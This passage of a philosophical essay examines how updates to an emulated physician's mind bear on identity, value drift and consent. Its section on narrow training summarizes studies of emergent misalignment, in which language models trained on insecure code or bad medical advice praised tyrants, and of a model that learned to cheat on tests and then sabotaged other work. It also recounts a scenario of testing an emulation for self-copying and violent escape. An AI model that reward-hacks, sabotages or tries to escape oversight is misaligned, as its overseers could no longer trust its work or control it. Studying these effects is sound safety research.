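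Asking about obligations is another way to tell the meanings apart, because a debt belongs to a particular individual, however much that individual changes. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) told 289 Americans about a woman who takes out a $10,000 loan, gets a speeding ticket and then needs a partial brain transplant. Some read that she had afterwards forgotten how to swim, others that she had lost her conscience. Participants saw the woman without a conscience as much more of a different person. But 87% of participants said she still had to repay the loan and 92% that she had to pay the ticket, and the answers did not depend on which faculty she had lost. More than a third of them had failed an attention check, though this did not appear to affect the results.

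The answers were less uniform when two people swapped whole brains. In one experiment, 300 people decided whose bank account should cover a $2,000 debt. Of those who thought somebody still owed it, half charged the body that had incurred the debt, 21% charged the mind that had, and the rest split the sum. In a sample of 1,500 chosen to resemble the American population, those who had understood the story chose the mind more often than the body. For a fine, 35% chose the mind and 26% the body, and for a prison sentence, 41% chose the mind and 11% the body. Protzko and colleagues also questioned 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers, who chose the body more often than laypeople did, perhaps because a body is easier to identify when someone has to enforce a contract.

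Hamm (2023), in *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?*, reported Protzko's view that lawyers may have to weigh in if anyone ever uploads a mind. But none of the participants considered an upload. In a brain swap, the debt could belong to either of two living bodies. The physician's body is long gone, so people who think debts stay with the body might say that hers died with it, or they might assign them to her mind because nothing else is left.

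Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, asked about duties owed to the changed person. Their 290 participants imagined that a scientist had swapped the brains of someone they loved and a stranger, and that there was enough medicine to save only one of the two patients. If both had lost their consciences, 23% of participants would save neither, compared with 5% if both had lost their memories and 7% if neither mind had changed. But in a second experiment with 288 people, losing conscience no longer had a special effect on identity, and losing memories weakened the felt duty to care for the patient as much as losing conscience did. Everett and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also doubt that identity and similarity can be fully separated, since Parfit's psychological connectedness includes lasting traits and so depends partly on similarity.

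The values of the person judging also affect the verdict. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), about 800 people rated how well a change reflected someone's true self. Morally good changes averaged 6.8 and bad ones 5.2. *One—But Not the Same* cites a 2015 finding by Kevin Tobia that people more readily say someone is still the same person after a moral improvement than after a decline. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give morality less extra weight, or none, when they judge identity. If an update made the physician agree with her employers, they might sincerely believe it had brought out her real character.

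These experiments can help the hospital predict how her family will react and decide which traits to test most carefully. But they can't establish whether she still exists after an update, just as a survey couldn't establish whether DigiDave is Dave.

### How new knowledge changes values

An update can change what the physician cares about even when it works perfectly, because some of her values depend on facts. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. A doctor who learned otherwise would come to see this routine practice as cruel because she had always opposed causing needless pain. The new fact would change only how she applied that value. If the physician's views shift in this way, the update has not harmed her.

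Medical knowledge also comes with values that facts alone don't settle. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar 1979 survey at a hospital in Rochester, New York, 97% preferred to tell them. Preferences changed partly because treatment had improved, but also because doctors had come to believe that patients had a right to know, even if the news made them miserable. Engineers who retrained the physician to answer as a modern doctor would give her the modern view of such questions along with the modern drug doses. She might have accepted that view after hearing the arguments for it, but retraining can change her view without her hearing them.

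Learning can also change values through new experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like when they could not have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses Paul's example of the durian, a fruit whose taste no description can convey. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences, values or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example that can be both.

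Such experiences are a problem for the usual account of rational choice, which tells people to compare how much they would value each outcome. Before having a child, someone may not know what parenthood will be like for them, and it may change the preferences they would use to judge it. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, adds that one risk is becoming someone you now find morally objectionable. The physician would face this risk if she spent two subjective years caring for the dying, or merged with another branch.

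A change that comes from experience isn't necessarily an improvement. Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues reported in 2009 that medical students' scores on an empathy questionnaire fell during their third year, when they began spending most of their time with patients. Later researchers have disputed how large and how general the decline is. If training can reduce empathy in ordinary students, several subjective years of training in a virtual hospital could reduce the physician's, even if no engineer edited her parameters. She could at least describe what had happened to her, and others could judge whether she had learned something or only become tired.

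In the third case, the change has no reason behind it, and this is the only one of the three kinds that is plainly damage. Some patients with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, though they have learned nothing that makes gambling more worthwhile, and they usually stop when the dose falls. *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders* notes that studies have also reported significant changes in patients' psychological traits as a by-product of neurotechnology for Parkinson's. If retraining the physician on drug doses made her impatient, nothing about the doses would justify her impatience.

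The three can be hard to tell apart in practice. An edit might give the physician a new fact and accidentally make her colder towards patients who smoke. If the fact was about smoking, she could easily think it was the reason for her change in attitude.

### Narrow training and general conduct

Language models provide the closest measured case of learning that changed the learner's character as a side effect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that contained security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers praised tyrants or recommended that AI enslave people. The researchers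 named the effect emergent misalignment. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached about 50% in a newer model.

In one control experiment, which is especially relevant to the physician, the researchers trained another copy on the same faulty code but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for teaching a security class. That copy's general behavior hardly changed. Since the code was identical, the broad change in the earlier copy must have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote the code.

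Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect later in 2025 by training models on bad medical advice. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and changing a very small set of added parameters was enough to cause the effect. In work published in 2025 and 2026, the group investigated why the models did not just learn to be bad at medicine. They could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the models learned general misconduct, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the parameters. The penalty is a version of the term D that engineers would use to protect the rest of the physician's mind.

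In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity in misaligned models that were associated with morally dubious characters in the original model. Strengthening one of these patterns made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it improved a misaligned one. This suggests that the training that misaligned the models had mostly strengthened a kind of character they could already represent. Further training on only a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored the model's conduct.

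Researchers at Anthropic found a different remedy in November 2025. They had let a model learn to cheat on programming tests, and it went on to sabotage other work. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. As with the security class, the effect on the model's wider behavior depended on how the training framed the act.

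Suppose the hospital wants the physician to keep appointments to ten minutes and retrains her on examples in which a doctor cuts patients short. The smallest change that fits those examples might make her care less about patients. Examples that also showed a crowded waiting room might teach her a rule about time instead.

There are good reasons to doubt that a brain would react so dramatically. Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, so they can already imitate many characters, and a little training may be enough to switch between them. The physician has one character, formed over seventy years and supported by her emotions and habits. People can learn to bluff at poker without becoming dishonest with their families. The researchers also used deliberately harmful examples, while the physician's lessons would mostly be true. But people learn poker through the brain's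 own plasticity, whereas retraining would use the same kind of algorithm that changed the models. If kindness and clinical judgment share connections in her brain, the algorithm could change both for the same reason. Frontotemporal dementia shows that a person's moral conduct can deteriorate while much of their memory survives, though the cause is tissue damage rather than learning.

### The dispute over value drift

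A single update might change the physician's values too little for anyone to notice. The longer-term worry is value drift, a gradual change in what a mind ultimately cares about.

Some writers on AI safety argue that nobody could make an emulation much more intelligent without changing its values. What a person wants, all things considered, is very detailed, and losing even a small part of the detail could matter a great deal. Nobody has a theory that specifies all this detail exactly, so engineers can't hold it constant. Rough tests, such as whether the emulation still seems kind, may fail once the mind is unlike any that people have known. The errors also don't correct themselves. An emulation that has come to care slightly less about honesty has slightly less reason to restore its old concern, and the next change starts from that weaker concern.

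The argument depends on whether anything pulls the values back. Suppose each monthly update moves the physician's values one unit in a random direction. After ten years, or 120 updates, she would typically be about √120, or 11, units from where she started. If every update pushed her the same way, perhaps because the hospital always rewarded speed, she would be 120 units away. If the updates were random but her daughter, her colleagues and her own memories pulled her back each month by a tenth of the distance she had moved, the typical distance would level off at about 2.3 units. The units are invented, but even a weak pull makes a large difference over time.

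People do have such forces in their lives, so the argument may prove too much. Medical students become far more capable without a theory of preference, and most still love their parents afterwards. The argument is more convincing for a mind that engineers have redesigned to think in new ways than for a physician who learns thirty years of pharmacology. A critic can also accept some drift in exchange for a large benefit. Defenders reply that they don't object to moral growth, because a person's deepest preferences may include a wish to grow in certain ways. They object to changes that the person, guided by those preferences, would not have chosen.

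In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), the AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth is more hopeful. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and thinks that for some people the two could share almost exactly the same goals. Exceptions include an emulation that someone has tortured or run at 10,000 times normal speed until it went mad. His evidence is mostly how he expects he would feel, which is weak support for a claim about typical people.

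Even on this view, the agreement would probably not last. Wyeth expects an emulation made from a single scan to drift away from its original unless someone acts to prevent it. The emulation would have to keep studying the original to remember accurately what she wanted. The physician's original is dead, so the physician would have to study a branch started from the first snapshot instead.

Wyeth also points out that many values refer to the person who holds them. He wants to spend thousands of years solving mathematical problems himself, and would not be satisfied if someone else solved them. Two branches that have not drifted can come into conflict because they share such a value. For example, both may love the same daughter and each may want to be the one who visits her on Sunday.

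### Endorsement by the changed mind

A common reply to worries about drift is that people usually endorse how they have changed. Few adults want their teenage priorities back. If the physician thinks after an update that her new values are better, it may seem presumptuous to call them damaged.

But the physician would be using her new values to judge those same values. Someone who has come to care more about efficiency than comfort will approve of the change, and would approve just as much if it had been an engineer's mistake. The bias in judgments about the true self could make this problem worse. If people see a change they consider good as revealing who someone really is, the physician may feel that an accidental change has made her more herself.

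The physician might not notice that her view had changed. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral issues and secretly reversed the meaning of two of their answers. When the participants went back over their answers, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. A confident explanation from the physician is therefore weak evidence that she reached her new view through reasoning.

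A person's approval of a change counts for more if they also wanted it beforehand. *Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery* (2025) reports that transformative changes of personality are rare after psychiatric neurosurgery, and that patients often say things like "I feel like myself again". Taken alone, such statements would show only that the changed person approves. But many of these patients had complained before surgery that their symptoms overrode what they wanted, so the earlier person had asked for the change that the later person approves of.

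Approval at each step is not enough if there are many steps, because each monthly version of the physician might approve of the next for ten years while the first would be horrified by the last. The hospital can detect this only by comparing each new version with the first as well as with the one just before it.

Giving the first version a veto could block changes for the better. A doctor from 1961 might have been appalled by colleagues who told patients bluntly that they had cancer, but we don't think medicine should have kept to her standards. She also lacked experiences that might have changed her mind. Her objection is better treated as a reason to find out what caused the change. If the later version can show the earlier one what she learned, and the earlier one then agrees, that supports the change much more strongly than the later version's approval alone.

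### Checking the physician's values

The hospital could design its checks to distinguish changes that have reasons from changes that don't. Before the update, the physician would write down which of her commitments depend on facts and what evidence would change her mind. She would also work through a hundred realistic cases in which acting on her values means giving something up, such as admitting an error that nobody else has noticed or taking her daughter's call during a busy clinic. Her conduct in these cases would be better evidence than her answers to a questionnaire.

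Engineers would then start three branches from the same snapshot. They would edit or retrain the first, let the second study the same material in the ordinary way, and leave the third without the new knowledge. If the first two branches' behavior diverged from the third's in the same way, the knowledge itself would probably be the cause. If only the first changed, the likely cause would be the method. Study can also cause drift, so a change only in the second branch might come from isolation or fatigue.

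Suppose two unedited branches usually make different choices in 8 of the 100 cases because of random noise, and the updated branch differs from an unedited one in 15. Noise alone would produce 15 or more differences less than 2% of the time. But which choices changed matters more than how many. Ten of the differences might involve treatments that the physician now knows to be dangerous. If she hides her own mistakes in the other five, and no unedited branch ever does, the hospital should reject the update, even if she does very well on the licensing examination.

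For each unexpected change, the testers could ask her what she would do if the new fact were false. If she has stopped recommending hormone therapy to protect the heart because of the trial, she should say she would recommend it again if the trial had come out the other way. If she has become brusque with patients and would stay brusque whatever any trial had found, the new facts are not her reason. She could give the expected answer without meaning it, so the testers should also put a branch in a simulated hospital where the evidence supports the opposite conclusion and watch what she does.

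People who knew her could judge the branches without knowing which was which. Her daughter might notice a coldness that no test was designed to detect. The panel should include people who disagree about medicine and morals, because each will tend to see changes they like as true to her character. An unedited branch could also hear the updated one explain herself, then say whether she finds the reasons persuasive.

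These checks would all miss some values that rarely show in behavior. A doctor may go her whole career without being ordered to harm a patient. Testers could stage such an order, but a doctor who suspected a test might refuse for that reason alone.

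## Whose consent an update needs

The hospital can test an update on branches to get a fair idea of what it would do to the physician, but the tests don't establish that anyone has agreed to it. A surgeon with excellent results still needs the patient's consent, and engineers who plan to change what a person believes presumably need that person's consent too.

Consent to an update might come from several sources. The woman whose brain the technicians scanned may have signed a form. The emulation can accept or refuse the update beforehand, and approve of it or regret it afterwards. A branch that has already had the update can report on it.

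### Information, capacity and freedom

Doctors ordinarily treat consent as valid if the patient understands what will happen, can weigh it up, and decides without deceit or pressure. An emulation could fail to meet these conditions in ways other patients can't.

To consent, the physician needs to know what the update will change and what it might damage, and her engineers are themselves unsure about the damage. Directly editing a single belief raises an odder problem. To explain the edit about hormone therapy, the engineers would have to tell her about the trial that discredited her view. If the explanation convinces her, she no longer needs the edit, and if it doesn't, she would be agreeing to believe something she thinks is false. The problem is smaller for large updates, because a description of pharmacology is enough for her to agree to learn thirty years of it, as it is for students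 when they enrol.

Capacity is the ability to understand the relevant facts, reason about them and communicate a choice. Engineers could reduce the physician's capacity by running her without sleep or making her less suspicious of strangers, yet she might sound as fluent as ever. Anyone who declares her incapable gains power over her, so a hospital that wants the update should not assess her.

Her freedom to refuse is at risk even if nobody threatens her. Suppose she has only a 5% chance of agreeing each time she is asked. If the hospital started fifty branches from the same snapshot and varied the wording of the question, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would agree. The hospital could then keep that branch and delete the rest, leaving a well-informed yes from a competent person and no trace of the refusals. To prevent this, a rule on consent would have to count the answers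 of every branch asked.

### The form signed before the scan

The nearest existing equivalent to the physician's form is an advance directive, in which people leave instructions for their medical care in case they become unable to decide. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, summarise the best-known hard case, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced in 1993. Margo has advanced dementia. She spends hours looking at the same magazines, eats heartily and seems happy. But years earlier she had asked that nobody prolong her life in this condition. If she catches pneumonia, her doctors must decide whether to withhold a simple antibiotic.

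Dworkin sided with the earlier self. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asked why we respect people's choices when we think they are choosing badly. He argued that it can't only be because people usually know their own interests best, since we also let people smoke who admit that smoking is bad for them and wish they could stop. He concluded that autonomy matters mainly because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Someone who cares about the shape of her whole life will care how it ends, so he thought respect for her autonomy includes following her earlier decisions once she is incompetent. He called this precedent autonomy, and accepted that it can count against treating a patient who now pleads to live.

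He set two limits. The patient must have considered the circumstances she is now in when she made the earlier decision, and she must not have changed her mind while she was still competent. He illustrated the second with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident he will be appalled tomorrow. But if he begs while deranged by an accident, and would be appalled on recovering, giving him the blood violates his autonomy.

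The emulated physician is competent, so under Dworkin's own theory her refusal cancels the form. The form might also fail the first test, because the woman who signed it thirty years ago could hardly have had this kind of retraining in mind.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), argued that patients' earlier wishes should not control their care even after they lose competence. Competent people revise their ideas of a good life as their circumstances change, and an incompetent patient has lost the chance to put such revisions into effect. A directive also lacks current information about treatments and the conversations with family and doctors that help people decide. Dresser also used Parfit's theory of identity to argue that if few psychological connections remain between the signer and the patient, the signer has no more right than a stranger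 to decide what happens to the patient. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she added that people often overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being.

Dworkin's supporters can answer that some interests outlast our awareness of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who cared about his wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake after he dies. Perhaps the woman who signed the form cared above all about treating patients again, and retraining the emulation would serve that wish. The emulation then has a reason to consider retraining, but she can weigh that reason herself.

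The form is no more binding if the woman died in the scanner and the emulation is someone new. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that an earlier individual may have something like a property right over a successor who is no longer a person, but that controlling a successor who is still a person would violate her rights. So the signer had no authority over the emulation if they are different people, and even if they are the same person, she can change her mind.

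The hospital might try to avoid a refusal by editing the snapshot before starting it. There is some precedent for acting on a form when nobody is awake to object. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek, 2022) describes a preprinted Dutch form that covers the possibility that a doctor will act on a request the signer might have changed her mind about had she been fully conscious. But doctors rely on such forms because they can't wake the patient and ask. The hospital can start the unedited physician and ask her, so it has little excuse for relying on a form.

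If there were no form, the hospital might argue that such a devoted doctor would surely have agreed. Dresser describes a 1980 Massachusetts case that shows the danger of this reasoning. A court allowed the family of Earle Spring, a 78-year-old man with senility, to end his dialysis because his wife and son believed he would have wanted this. Yet he had accepted dialysis while apparently competent, and press reports said he had told nurses he wanted to live. Dworkin also rejected such guesses as a basis for precedent autonomy, which requires a decision the person actually made.

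### The emulation's answer before the update

The emulated physician has the most obvious claim to decide, because she is a competent adult and the engineers want to edit her mind. She also knows things the signer didn't, such as the current year and what the engineers propose.

But she would be deciding with the same outdated knowledge that the update is meant to correct. A doctor who thinks interferon is still the best treatment for hepatitis C may see no need for retraining. She may also overestimate how strange she would feel afterwards, as Dresser described. These are reasons to give her better information and more time, but they don't show that she is incompetent. Dworkin distinguished the ability to handle a particular problem from the general capacity to direct one's life, and based the right to autonomy on the second. On his view, the physician can be a poor judge of hepatitis drugs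 and still have the right to decide about changes to her own mind.

Patients are entitled to a doctor who knows current medicine, so a hospital can keep an emulated doctor off the wards until her knowledge is up to date. That restricts her work without editing her mind against her will. The restriction would become coercion if losing her job meant losing the computer she runs on.

### Approval afterwards

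The update may have produced the updated physician's approval of her new knowledge, just as it may have produced her approval of new values. Her approval is therefore a poor guide to whether she should have agreed, even though she can say that she alone knows what it is like to have the knowledge and that she has to live with it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains why in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018).

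Suppose E is the outcome in which she accepts the edit and N the outcome in which she does not. Let U_E be the value she would place on an outcome after the edit, and U_N the value she would place on it without the edit. She is glad she accepted if

U_E(E) > U_E(N)

But to know which choice leaves her later self better satisfied, we have to compare U_E(E) with U_N(N), which is how much the unedited physician would value her own life. Pettigrew adds that the physician's present values also count.

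He illustrates the difference with two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and is then served the sorbet. On the second, the diner takes a pill that makes them hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less, and is then served the ice cream. The second diner is glad to have been given ice cream instead of sorbet, but the first has the better meal. Similarly, an edit could make the physician glad she accepted it simply by making her despise the alternative.

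People can also come to approve of a plain violation. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child, and that his government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to change his mind. He adopts, comes to love the child, and is happy about the manipulation when he learns of it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed judging an influence by whether people approve of it by their own standards. By that test the government did nothing wrong, but Pettigrew thinks its actions still seem incompatible with autonomy. If engineers retrained the physician overnight without asking and she thanked them in the morning, her thanks would be a reason not to reverse the change, but would not mean that she had permitted it.

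### A branch that has tried the update

A test branch could give the physician a report from someone who shared her whole life until last week and has since had the procedure. No patient has ever had such a report. People considering having a child can ask parents, but those parents were different people from them to begin with.

The branch's gratitude is weak evidence that the edit was good, however, if edits tend to produce gratitude either way. Suppose 95% of branches would be grateful after a good edit and 90% after a bad one. If the physician initially thought the edit was equally likely to be good or bad, a grateful report should raise her estimate that it was good only from 50% to 51%, while a complaint should lower it from 50% to 33%. She should therefore ask the branch about things others can check, such as whether she still calls her daughter and which patients she finds tiresome.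 She should also talk to an unedited branch that has spent the same week studying, because Pettigrew's comparison needs both lives.

Even a perfectly reliable branch could only advise the physician. She cannot consent on the physician's behalf, just as one identical twin cannot consent to the other's operation.

The edit on the branch also needs consent. If the physician agrees to the trial and the hospital then copies her, the original and the copy both remember agreeing. But the physician may have pictured herself as the one who waits for the report. A copy who learns that she will be edited has new and alarming information, and should be free to withdraw.

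### Weighing past, present and future values

Pettigrew compares a person to a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive and makes decisions for them all. She should give each outcome a value that is a weighted average of the values the different selves place on it:

U(outcome) = α₁U₁(outcome) + α₂U₂(outcome) + α₃U₃(outcome)

A self gets more weight the more memories, beliefs and values she shares with the present one. A past self can also get more weight for sacrifices that benefited the present self. The woman who paid for the scan might have such a claim.

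Here are some invented numbers for the physician, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last row gives the value she would later place on whichever outcome she had chosen.

| Self | Weight | Accept the edit | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 0.1 | 6 | 4 |
| Now | 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Later | 0.4 | 9 | 6 |

Accepting scores 5.2 and refusing scores 6.3, so she should refuse. If her present self had a weight of 0.3 and her later self 0.6, accepting would score 6.6 and refusing 6.1, so she should accept. The answer depends on weights that nobody can measure. It also assumes that the satisfaction of different selves fits on one scale, a problem Pettigrew devotes a chapter to.

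The weights give some protection against drastic edits. An edit that replaced most of the physician's values would leave a later self with little connection to her, so that self's approval would count for less. But engineers could offset the lower weight by making the later self extremely enthusiastic about the edit.

Pettigrew's theory uses only the present self's beliefs about facts, so the physician would estimate the edit's benefits using the medical knowledge that the edit would replace. The theory is about what it is rational for her to choose, and it doesn't justify the hospital in making the calculation for her and imposing the result.

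### Binding oneself and being changed back

The physician might want to limit what her later self can decide. Dresser retells Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Parfit thought she could plausibly believe that her older husband couldn't release her from a promise she made to the younger one. Dresser notes that we might also ask why a promise to someone who no longer exists should override the strong interests of her present husband.

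Pettigrew traces the dispute to an unsettled question about whose autonomy matters. Someone who installs an app that cuts off social media after five minutes takes an option away from a later self who will want it. The app reduces autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self, but it may be a way of exercising autonomy if autonomy belongs to the whole person. Pettigrew also objects to theories that require people to follow their earlier plans whatever happens, because such theories would give past selves too much control over present ones.

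Some arrangements restrict the later self much less than others. Before years of high-speed training, the physician could ask the staff to wait two subjective days before acting on any request to edit away her loneliness. Her later self would have time to think and would still make the decision. A clause requiring engineers to edit her even if she objected would remove that choice. She could also restrict the hospital instead of herself, with a rule against editing her willingness to be edited.

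A right to be changed back, which seems a simpler safeguard, would help the physician only if she disliked an update. She would never use it against an edit that had made her content, which is the kind she most needs protection from. If someone else, such as a trustee she had appointed beforehand, could use the right on her behalf, that person might have to impose a second edit on her while she was competent and refusing it.

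Dworkin's example of the deranged Jehovah's Witness suggests a way to divide these cases. The physician's earlier instruction to restore her should prevail if the update damaged her general capacity to run her life, but her present refusal should count if the update left her competent with different values. The boundary isn't sharp, because Dworkin thought choices radically unlike a person's earlier values might be a sign of lost capacity. A trustee could use that suggestion to reverse almost any change the trustee disliked, so the physician would be wise to list in advance the kinds of damage that justify reversal.

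### Manufactured consent

If the physician kept refusing, the hospital could edit her until she agreed. This would be manufactured consent, which is agreement that exists only because someone altered a mind to produce it.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) take as their main example Emma, an imagined emulation whose developers mould her into a useful worker, and argue that her consent would not justify this treatment. The process that produces her consent has to start before she consents, so her consent can't authorise it. The developers also have to deceive her to test her, so her agreement isn't informed. Bradley and Saad argue that consent to treatment that would normally be a severe harm, and that mainly benefits others, needs stronger evidence than usual, just as doctors already ask more of someone donating a kidney to a stranger than of a patient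 having a routine procedure. Emma's mind also changes so much that she might agree at one stage and not at the next.

The first of these objections does not apply when someone consents before her willingness is altered. A patient who is terrified of needles can ask for a sedative so that she will accept an injection she wants. The drug produces her willingness when the needle arrives, but she consented before she took it. The physician could similarly ask engineers to calm her fear of retraining. The agreement she gave before they altered her would then justify the retraining.

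A mind that wanted its role from the start would have no earlier wishes to override. In an example from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, which Bradley and Saad discuss, a conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe longs to plunge into the Sun and send back data. It knows its makers gave it this desire and is delighted that they did. The philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a machine that makes people to order, and argues that it would be permissible to make people who want above all to serve us. Schwitzgebel and Garza think a probe built to die gladly for a trivial purpose would lack self-respect, so making it would be wrong. Adam Bales argued in 2024 that designing beings with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

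Petersen's argument covers only minds that never wanted anything but the work they were made for, so even if it holds for Sun Probe, it does not apply to the physician. She has seventy years of her own values, and an edit that made her long to work for the hospital would overwrite them.

### Whether upbringing is any different

A defender of such edits can reply that nobody chooses the values that guide their consent. Parents, schools and genes shaped the physician's values before she could object, and we still accept her consent. As Pettigrew explains, Kant thought that autonomous preferences must come from the will alone, but later philosophers require only that people would endorse their preferences on reflection. After the edit, the physician might well endorse her new preferences in this way.

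An emulation's endorsement of an edit would show little if the edit had also produced that endorsement. But a person's upbringing could also lead them to endorse how they were raised, so this objection is not enough to dismiss an appeal to the emulation's endorsement.

Children need some upbringing because, unlike the physician, they have no settled values that their parents could leave alone. Parents also work slowly, by example and argument as well as reward, on a child who can resist and who meets people with other ideas. We object when these features are missing. If parents isolated their son and punished every doubt so that he would gladly work for them unpaid, few of us would take his contentment at thirty as proof that he was free. The comparison with upbringing therefore gives us reason to object to some parenting as well as some edits. It also suggests that an update would be acceptable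 if it gave the physician reasons and let her reject them, since that would be close to education.

An emulation also allows a test that nobody can run on a human childhood. The hospital could restart the physician from a snapshot taken before anyone tried to influence her, tell her everything the engineers want to do, and ask whether she agrees. If she does, her later willingness has a basis the engineers didn't create, but if she refuses, they know her later agreement depends on what they did to her.

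### A refusal, a grateful branch and an old form

Suppose the engineers propose a night of retraining that would bring the physician's knowledge up to date. She refuses and says she would rather study. A test branch that has had the retraining calls it the best thing that ever happened to her. The hospital's lawyer then finds a form, signed the week before the scan, that allows any update needed for clinical work.

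| Basis for deciding | If she is competent | If damage has made her incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent autonomy (Dworkin) | Her refusal replaces the form | The form decides, if it contemplated this retraining |
| Present interests (Dresser) | Her refusal stands | Her present interests decide, whatever she signed |
| The signer was a different person | The form has no authority | The form has none if the emulation is still a person; otherwise philosophers disagree |
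| Weighted values (Pettigrew) | She should consider the signer's wishes and the branch's satisfaction, then choose | The theory doesn't settle who should choose for her |
| Later approval alone | The hospital may retrain her | The hospital may retrain her |

Only the last row lets the hospital overrule a competent refusal, and it would also have allowed the covert campaign in Pettigrew's adoption story. Even when she can no longer decide for herself, her objections may matter. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia keep some right to present autonomy because it gives them a sense of liberty.

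The hospital also has little need to force the retraining on her, because at high speed her studies would take little more than a day of its time. After six subjective months she might decide that she prefers the retraining, and the hospital could accept her answer then. The same reasoning would apply if the old form had forbidden every edit and she now wanted one. The form would not bind her, because she would be competent and would have changed her mind.

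## What is owed to an emulation that can be modified

An update can go badly for the physician even if she agreed to it. The hospital still has to decide how much to tell her about the changes, whether to keep her earlier version, and who will look after her if the engineers damage her. Much of the argument about these duties starts from an imagined emulation whose makers ignored nearly all of them.

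### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad set the story of Emma, the emulation moulded into a useful worker, in 2080. A company called OpenMind builds her from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so at first she is an incoherent mixture with hardly any beliefs or desires. Engineers adjust her parameters by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles a dream or a psychosis, and after about a million more it becomes coherent. The company then spends another ten million subjective years, which take just under two years of clock time, making her safe and useful.

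The engineers repeatedly trick Emma into believing that she has escaped, and watch whether she tries to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she makes the wrong choice, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. They induce stress or fear whenever she has a thought they don't want, until she stops having it. They also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. By the end she holds the values they chose and experiences them as her own.

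Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this treatment. The company wrongs Emma by creating her for such a life, watching her constantly, confining her, exploiting her labour and denying her any political voice. The remaining wrongs come mainly from modifying her:

- **Destruction.** The engineers delete whole copies of Emma. The company can't easily call this self-defence, because many of the copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and it had created the danger from the others itself.
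- **Suffering.** Emma feels the fear that the engineers use to train her, and the grief of bereavements they stage to see whether her values hold.
- **Deception.** A mind that knows it is being tested can behave well until its release, so the engineers have to mislead her about where she is.
- **Brainwashing.** When Emma begins to think that humans should not dominate AI systems, the engineers delete the belief.
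- **Stunting.** They cap her abilities and weaken her capacity to improve herself or revise her values, for reasons that don't benefit her.

Bradley and Saad don't predict that a typical emulation would go through all of this. The physician wouldn't need to, because she wakes with a coherent mind. But a hospital that tested her updates carefully would still stop some branches and deceive others with staged cases, so it might commit some of the same wrongs on a smaller scale.

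### What might excuse the company

OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good on balance and that the realistic alternative was not to create her at all. It could also give her enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since many shoppers prefer cheaper meat to meat from animals that lived well. They also deny that benefits cancel wrongs. In an example they take from Schwitzgebel, having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her. Pleasure given to one copy of Emma also doesn't benefit another copy that the engineers deleted.

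The hospital can't defend a harmful edit with the similar argument that it would never have paid to restart the physician if it couldn't retrain her. Parents who have a child because they need help on the farm still owe that child a decent upbringing. Once the physician is awake, the hospital can run her without the edit, so leaving her in storage is the wrong comparison.

OpenMind could also argue that treating Emma well would be worse for everyone, because less scrupulous rivals would win the market or unsafe emulations might overpower humanity. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasoned this way about its rivals, they would together produce the race they feared. They add that people have often justified atrocities against outsiders by the benefits to their own group. These are better answers to the argument about rivals than to the one about safety, because a dangerous mind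 would be dangerous whatever other companies did. Bradley and Saad accept that anyone who creates such a mind has strong reason to align its values with human ones, which is why they would delay creating it, though delay is no longer possible once an emulation is running.

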